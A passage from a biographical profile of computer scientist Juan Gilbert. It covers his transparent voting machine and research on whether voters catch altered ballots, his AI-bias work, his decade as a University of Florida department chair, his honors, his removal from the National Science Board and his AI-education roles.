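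Bernhard and colleagues use an example to show why the rate at which voters correct errors matters. Suppose a candidate is losing by 1% in polling places with 1,000 voters each. Each flipped vote narrows the gap by two, so five uncorrected flips per polling place erase the ten-vote gap. If voters correct 20% of the errors, an attacker has to change 6.25 ballots per polling place on average, which produces 1.25 complaints. If they correct 80%, the attacker has to change 25, and 20 people complain. Officials could easily dismiss one complaint as a voter's mistake, but probably not 20.

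Bernhard and colleagues concluded that hand-marked paper is the safest choice until someone shows that voters actually verify machine-printed ballots. This challenges the idea behind Prime III, that all voters should use the same machine. If most people mark paper by hand and only those who need a machine use one, an attacker can change far fewer votes, but disabled voters again have to use a separate machine.

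### The transparent voting machine

Gilbert designed a voting machine that makes it hard for voters not to look at their printed choices. In late 2020 he received a transparent box with a 27-inch touchscreen, put a printer inside and connected it to Prime III. When the voter chooses a candidate, the machine immediately prints that choice on the paper behind the glass. To move to the next contest, the voter has to touch the screen directly over the printed name.

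In *A study of ballot anomaly detection with a transparent voting machine*, Gilbert, Laurenceau and Louis (2021) tested whether voters would notice if the machine printed one wrong vote on a ballot with 12 contests. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of voting machines, reports in *Juan Gilbert’s Transparent BMD*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that 36% of voters noticed and said so, while another 41% noticed but said nothing until asked.

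Gilbert and Louis add these together and compare the total, 77%, with the 40% from Michigan. They also cite a detection rate of 17.6% from *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020). But the 40% includes everyone who looked at their ballots, whether or not they found the error. It is fairer to compare the 36% who spoke up with Michigan's 6.6%, and the 77% who noticed with its 7.8%. The ballots and voters were different, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the design works much better than an ordinary machine with no reminders.

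Appel called it "a really good design idea" and thought it would be more dependable than reminders from poll workers, but he did not think it solved the problem. Even if improvements led three quarters of voters to notice an error and three quarters of those to speak up, machines hacked to steal 1% of the votes would still steal nearly half a percent. About one voter in 178 would complain, or more than 16,000 in a state with three million voters. In a very close race, officials would know that something was wrong but not who had won, and Appel saw no clear remedy.

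He also pointed out that hacked software could ignore Gilbert's procedure and print the whole ballot at the end, as an ordinary machine does, and voters might not know that this was wrong. In an unsigned comment under the post, someone who was evidently Gilbert predicted that voters would still notice more errors than on an ordinary machine, because the printout would be facing them. He added that he had no funding to test this, and proposed keeping one randomly chosen machine for practice, with a camera on it, to catch any change in behavior.

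The machine's second defense against malware is that it has no hard drive or network connection, runs from a Blu-ray disc that nobody can rewrite, and restarts after each voter. Gilbert and Louis tested this with two desktop computers and a version of Prime III that flipped votes in the first contest. The malware survived a restart on the computer with a hard drive and kept flipping votes, but on the computer that ran from a disc, it worked only until the next restart. They admit that this result is unsurprising. The disc itself remains a target, and the study did not cover attacks through suppliers. Officials could compare a suspect disc with a clean copy, but that would not recover votes already changed.

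In spring 2022 Gilbert emailed about half a dozen experts and challenged them to hack his voting machine. He offered them full access if they made every vote go to the same candidate. By September nobody had accepted. One had retired, another was in the hospital, and Appel told Undark that he lacked the resources to do it properly. Harri Hursti, who helps run the voting-machine hacking event at the DEF CON conference, said Gilbert had written to his personal address. Hursti later said the machine would be welcome at the next event if Gilbert followed its rules, including not requiring hackers to sign nondisclosure agreements. Dan Wallach of Rice University thought the machine was promising but worried about how long its parts would last. Certification could also cost Gilbert hundreds of thousands of dollars.

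Gilbert has argued that hand-marked ballots also have weaknesses. Blind voters cannot fill them in privately. If a voter skips a contest, a dishonest election worker with a pen can fill it in within three seconds, and nobody can detect it afterward. But he and Louis concede that such tampering does not scale, whereas one piece of malware could affect many machines.

### Bias in AI

In the research statement on his October 2025 CV, Gilbert writes that he is investigating how to identify and eliminate bias in AI and is interested in approaches that give "equitable outcomes/recommendations." This goes a little further than his argument for Applications Quest, which was based on treating every attribute alike.

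In 2023, Gilbert co-authored a paper on reducing bias by adding, removing or relabeling training data, and another on ethnic disparities in machine-learning diagnosis of a vaginal infection. A 2021 paper used divisive clustering, the group-splitting method also used in Applications Quest, to reduce bias in data where some groups have far more examples than others.

He has also worked on predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. From 2019 to 2022 he collaborated with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins as an investigator on a $509,000 National Science Foundation project on its ethics. Florida's share was $269,000. Gilbert and his co-authors published a review of predictive policing focused on fairness in 2021 and an article on five ethical challenges of data-driven policing in 2022.

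In 2008 Gilbert told The Daily Pennsylvanian that admissions officers who read applications "holistically" risk being biased toward different groups, and that software makes the decision "reproducible and measurable." Undark reports that Applications Quest is also meant for hiring, where the same argument would apply.

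## University of Florida: department chair, national adviser and Provost Fellow

Gilbert moved to the University of Florida in 2014 as one of its first hires under the Preeminence Initiative, a program meant to raise the university's national standing by recruiting faculty. Diverse reports that he came as the Andrew Banks Family Preeminence Endowed Chair, a professorship he still holds, and as associate chair for research in the Department of Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

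Diverse also reports that he brought four of Clemson's six Black computer science faculty with him. Gilbert was one of the six, so one or two stayed behind, depending on whether the four include him. His CV suggests that Kyla McMullen and Christina Gardner (now Gardner-McCune) were among those who moved. It lists them as investigators with him on a $922,495 NSF scholarship grant in 2019, all of which went to Florida.

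Less than a year after he arrived, the university made him chair of the department. He was 46.

### Ten years as chair

American department chairs usually assign teaching, lead the hiring of professors, advise on pay and tenure, and manage the department's budget. But a dean or provost usually decides the size of that budget and how many professors the department can hire. Florida had started expanding computing before Gilbert took over. According to the University of Florida's *Announcing New CISE Chair Juan Gilbert, Ph.D*, the department had hired ten professors in two years and expected to add at least two more. Provost Joe Glover spoke of "unprecedented growth" in the discipline, and engineering dean Cammy Abernathy said the college could not graduate enough computing students to satisfy employers.

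The same announcement describes the department's size in 2015. Here are its figures beside the ones Gilbert gives on his website for his time as chair:

| | University of Florida, 2015 | Gilbert, for 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,460 majors in computer science and computer engineering | Total enrollment of over 4,000 |
| Faculty | (no total) | More than 55 |
| Money | $4.7 million in external research funding | Annual budget of more than $10 million |

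The number of students grew to about 2.7 times its earlier level if the two figures cover the same groups, but "total enrollment" may include graduate students whom the count of majors left out. Growth seems to have sped up under Gilbert. The number of majors rose 7% in the two years before his appointment, from 1,365 to 1,460, and at that pace it would have reached only about 2,040 by 2025. But computing enrollment grew across the country in the same decade, so much of the increase would probably have come under any chair.

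The table does not show that research funding doubled, because the $4.7 million came from outside sponsors for research, while a department's annual budget normally pays for salaries and teaching too. But in the University of Florida's *Familiar faces selected to lead UF Engineering departments* (2025), Patrick Traynor, the cybersecurity researcher who succeeded Gilbert, credited Gilbert's tenure with "more than doubling our research expenditures."

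Expenditures are a separate measure from funding. If a professor wins $5 million for a five-year project, the department may count all $5 million as funding in the first year but spend only about $1 million a year. Spending in 2015 therefore depended partly on grants from several years earlier, and doubling the $4.7 million would not give a reliable figure for 2025. Traynor gave no dollar amounts or starting year, and some of any ten-year increase is inflation. As associate chair under Gilbert since 2018, he was well placed to know the numbers, but he was paying tribute to a colleague.

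Little of the increase could have come from Gilbert's own grants. The 15 awards on his CV that began after he became chair total about $5.9 million over the decade, including money for partner universities. The largest award held at Florida was $1.2 million from the William R. Kenan, Jr. Charitable Trust for a program called Computing and Society Engagement. If the department did double its research spending, other professors brought in most of the new money, including some whom Gilbert had helped to hire.

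The department created a PhD in human-centered computing while Gilbert was chair, and he describes himself as the creator of both this program and the one at Clemson. A separate doctorate lets a field set its own requirements, so students don't have to fit their work into a general computer science degree. On his website, Gilbert also credits the department with the university's "first online degree program" in the same period. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because Florida had opened an online college offering bachelor's degrees in 2014. He may mean the first in computing or engineering.

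Gilbert kept running his research group, the Computing for Social Good Lab, throughout. Of the 85 journal articles on his CV, 24 appeared from 2020 on, although the number fell from nine in 2020 to one in the first ten months of 2025. When he became chair, he and his students were trying to control drones with brain waves, and Intel gave $300,000 for work of this kind later that year. Other projects included a study of what people with visual impairments want from self-driving cars, and an app that lets police officers start a video call with a driver they have just stopped. Traynor (2025), writing as interim chair, reports an outstanding paper award for "InterestMe Math", software that rewrites math word problems around each student's career interests. DeKita Rembert wrote the paper as part of Gilbert's team. The idea resembles that of Gilbert's dissertation, but the software adapts to a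 student's interests instead of a learning style.

Gilbert's time as chair ended in the summer of 2025. In June the engineering college announced that Traynor would become interim chair on 1 July. Gilbert would become senior adviser to the dean on national engagement and continue to advise doctoral students and do research. The college gave no reason. In the same announcement, it named interim replacements for the heads of two other engineering units.

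Traynor served for a year. In June 2026 the college named Kevin Butler permanent chair after a search committee chose him unanimously. Butler, another cybersecurity researcher, came to Florida in 2014 through the same hiring program as Gilbert. Butler thanked Gilbert for "his decade of leadership as chair" in the University of Florida's *'A tremendous impact'*.

### The National Medal and the academies

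On 24 October 2023, President Joe Biden gave Gilbert the National Medal of Technology and Innovation, the country's highest honor for technological achievement, at the White House. Gilbert's website lists the medal under 2022 and the university's AI pages list it under 2023, presumably because the website uses the award year and the university uses the year of the ceremony. bdpatoday's *Dr. Juan Gilbert receives medal from President Biden* (2023) lists other recipients, including Charles W. Hull of the 3D-printing company 3D Systems and the cancer researcher Steven A. Rosenberg.

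The citation begins "For protecting democracy," but it credits Gilbert only with designs that "aim to make voting more secure and accessible." The cautious wording is fair, since only a few states and counties had used Prime III. The citation also praises him for making computer science "more representative of our Nation."

The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's page on Gilbert also describes Prime III as the first open-source voting system used in American state, local and federal elections. The university and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Juan E. Gilbert* use almost the same wording, so all three probably took the claim from one biography and don't confirm it independently.

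Gilbert told the University of Florida on the day of the ceremony that in the future "everyone is going to use technology to vote." Not all election security specialists want that. The Michigan team, for example, prefers hand-marked paper.

Gilbert is a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in his field, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the National Academy of Inventors. The IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, made him a fellow in 2023. A year later the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members come from every discipline, elected him in computer sciences, according to the University of Florida's *UF engineering professor elected to The American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2024). In 2025 Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore, gave him an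 honorary doctorate of science.

Three less familiar bodies have honored him since 2025 for his work in AI. He became a fellow of the International Academy of Artificial Intelligence Sciences (AAIS) in 2025 and of the International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) in 2026. The university announced in July 2026 that the National Academy of Artificial Intelligence (NAAI) had since elected him a member.

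Despite its name, the NAAI is an international organization, not one of the US National Academies. The University of Florida's *Celebrated researcher Juan Gilbert awarded NAAI membership* (2026) describes the organization's purpose as advancing AI, interdisciplinary research and academic collaboration worldwide. Michael Chu of the NAAI secretariat praised Gilbert's "sustained contributions to the advancement of artificial intelligence" without naming any particular work.

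It is unclear who nominates candidates to any of the three bodies, who votes on them or how many are rejected, so these honors are weak evidence of how AI researchers rate his work. His IEEE fellowship and American Academy membership are better evidence of his standing in computing generally.

### Eighteen months on the National Science Board

In October 2024, Biden appointed Gilbert as one of eight new members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF and advises the president and Congress. NSF had funded Gilbert's work since his first year at Auburn. In the University of Florida's *President Biden appoints UF professor to National Science Board*, he called "the ability to set the scientific agenda for the nation" a major responsibility.

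The board formally sets policy for an agency with a $9 billion budget and approves its large expenditures, according to Mervis (2026) in *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation's Governing Body*. Members serve for six years, so Gilbert's term would normally have run until 2030.

In practice, the board seems to have had little control over later events at NSF. Gilbert was a member when NSF cancelled grants en masse in April 2025, which probably ended his last award for iAAMCS. Panchanathan resigned as NSF's director that month. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reports that the agency still had no Senate-confirmed director a year later, although the White House had nominated Jim O'Neill in March 2026. Keivan Stassun, another board member, told Mervis that the White House was ignoring the board's authority and dictating policy at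 NSF.

On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, the White House personnel office emailed the members to dismiss them. *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the email as saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately." *National Science Board Dismissed* (FABBS, 2026), from a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, reports that the email went to all 22 members and gave no reason. Those dismissed included Biden's choices and several members President Donald Trump had appointed in his first term.

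The headline of Mervis's article gives 24 members, not 22. Twenty-four is probably the number of seats, since eight members are appointed every two years for six-year terms. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026) confirms that the board had 22 members at the time. The association also notes that the administration was then proposing to cut NSF's budget by 55% and close its directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences.

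Gilbert was almost certainly among the 22. The dismissal covered everyone on the board, and his website gives his years on it as 2024 to 2026, so he was included unless he had left earlier in 2026. The website does not mention the dismissal, the news reports do not name him, and he does not seem to have commented in public.

### Provost Fellow

Gilbert became a Provost Fellow in 2026, working for the office of the university's chief academic officer on the use and teaching of AI across the university. AI teaching was already widespread at Florida. Matthew Abramson, reviewing the 2025–26 academic year for the university, counts more than 200 AI courses, which enroll 14,000 students a year, and reports that 71% of the spring 2026 graduates had taken at least one.

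Gilbert is program chair of the Artificial Intelligence University Summit, or "AI for US". This is probably the next version of the AI² Summit, a conference for educators that the university's AI² Center started in 2025. The University of Florida's *Juan E. Gilbert, Ph.D* lists the center's annual conference among his responsibilities, which supports the connection but doesn't prove it.

The 2026 meeting in Orlando, held before the summit under his program, drew nearly 480 people from 129 institutions, according to the University of Florida's *AI² Summit highlights urgency, opportunity of AI in higher education* (2026). Sessions ranged from the basics of AI and its ethics to exercises that teachers could use immediately. Troy Vingom, chief information officer of Kutztown University, described a problem many attendees shared: professors feared that students would rely on AI instead of learning,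 while students feared that AI would take their jobs. Hans van Oostrom, the AI² Center's director, wanted universities to replace self-teaching with formal training. Gilbert has taken some of this training, and his website lists "AI in Higher Education", a micro-credential that Florida awards to faculty who finish a three-part online course.

Gilbert also serves on the university's AI Ethics and Policy Working Group, the duty closest to his research on bias. There is little public information about what the group has decided or whether it can set rules. It might consider whether professors should use software that claims to detect AI-written text. Abramson reports that a researcher in Gilbert's department found such detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts."

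His third job is to lead the faculty side of Florida's first Undergraduate Fellows in AI program. The fellows automatically join the university's AI certificate program, which consists of three courses covering the fundamentals, ethics, and AI in the student's own field. They also attend seminars and get project time on HiPerGator, the university's supercomputer. These details come from *How the University of Florida is leading education in AI*, an Inside Higher Ed article that the university paid for and the outlet's editorial staff did not write. The program is too new to know how its students will do.

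He is also helping with AI Scholars, an older program in which undergraduates do research with a professor. It selects 50 students a year, pays each of them $1,750 over two semesters, and has them write up their results as a research paper, according to the University of Florida's *Begin With Your Research Interest*. By 2026, it had 190 past and current participants. At Clemson, Gilbert had used early research to draw undergraduates toward doctorates, but he was recruiting mainly for his own division. AI Scholars is open to students from other fields, many of whom may never take another computing course.
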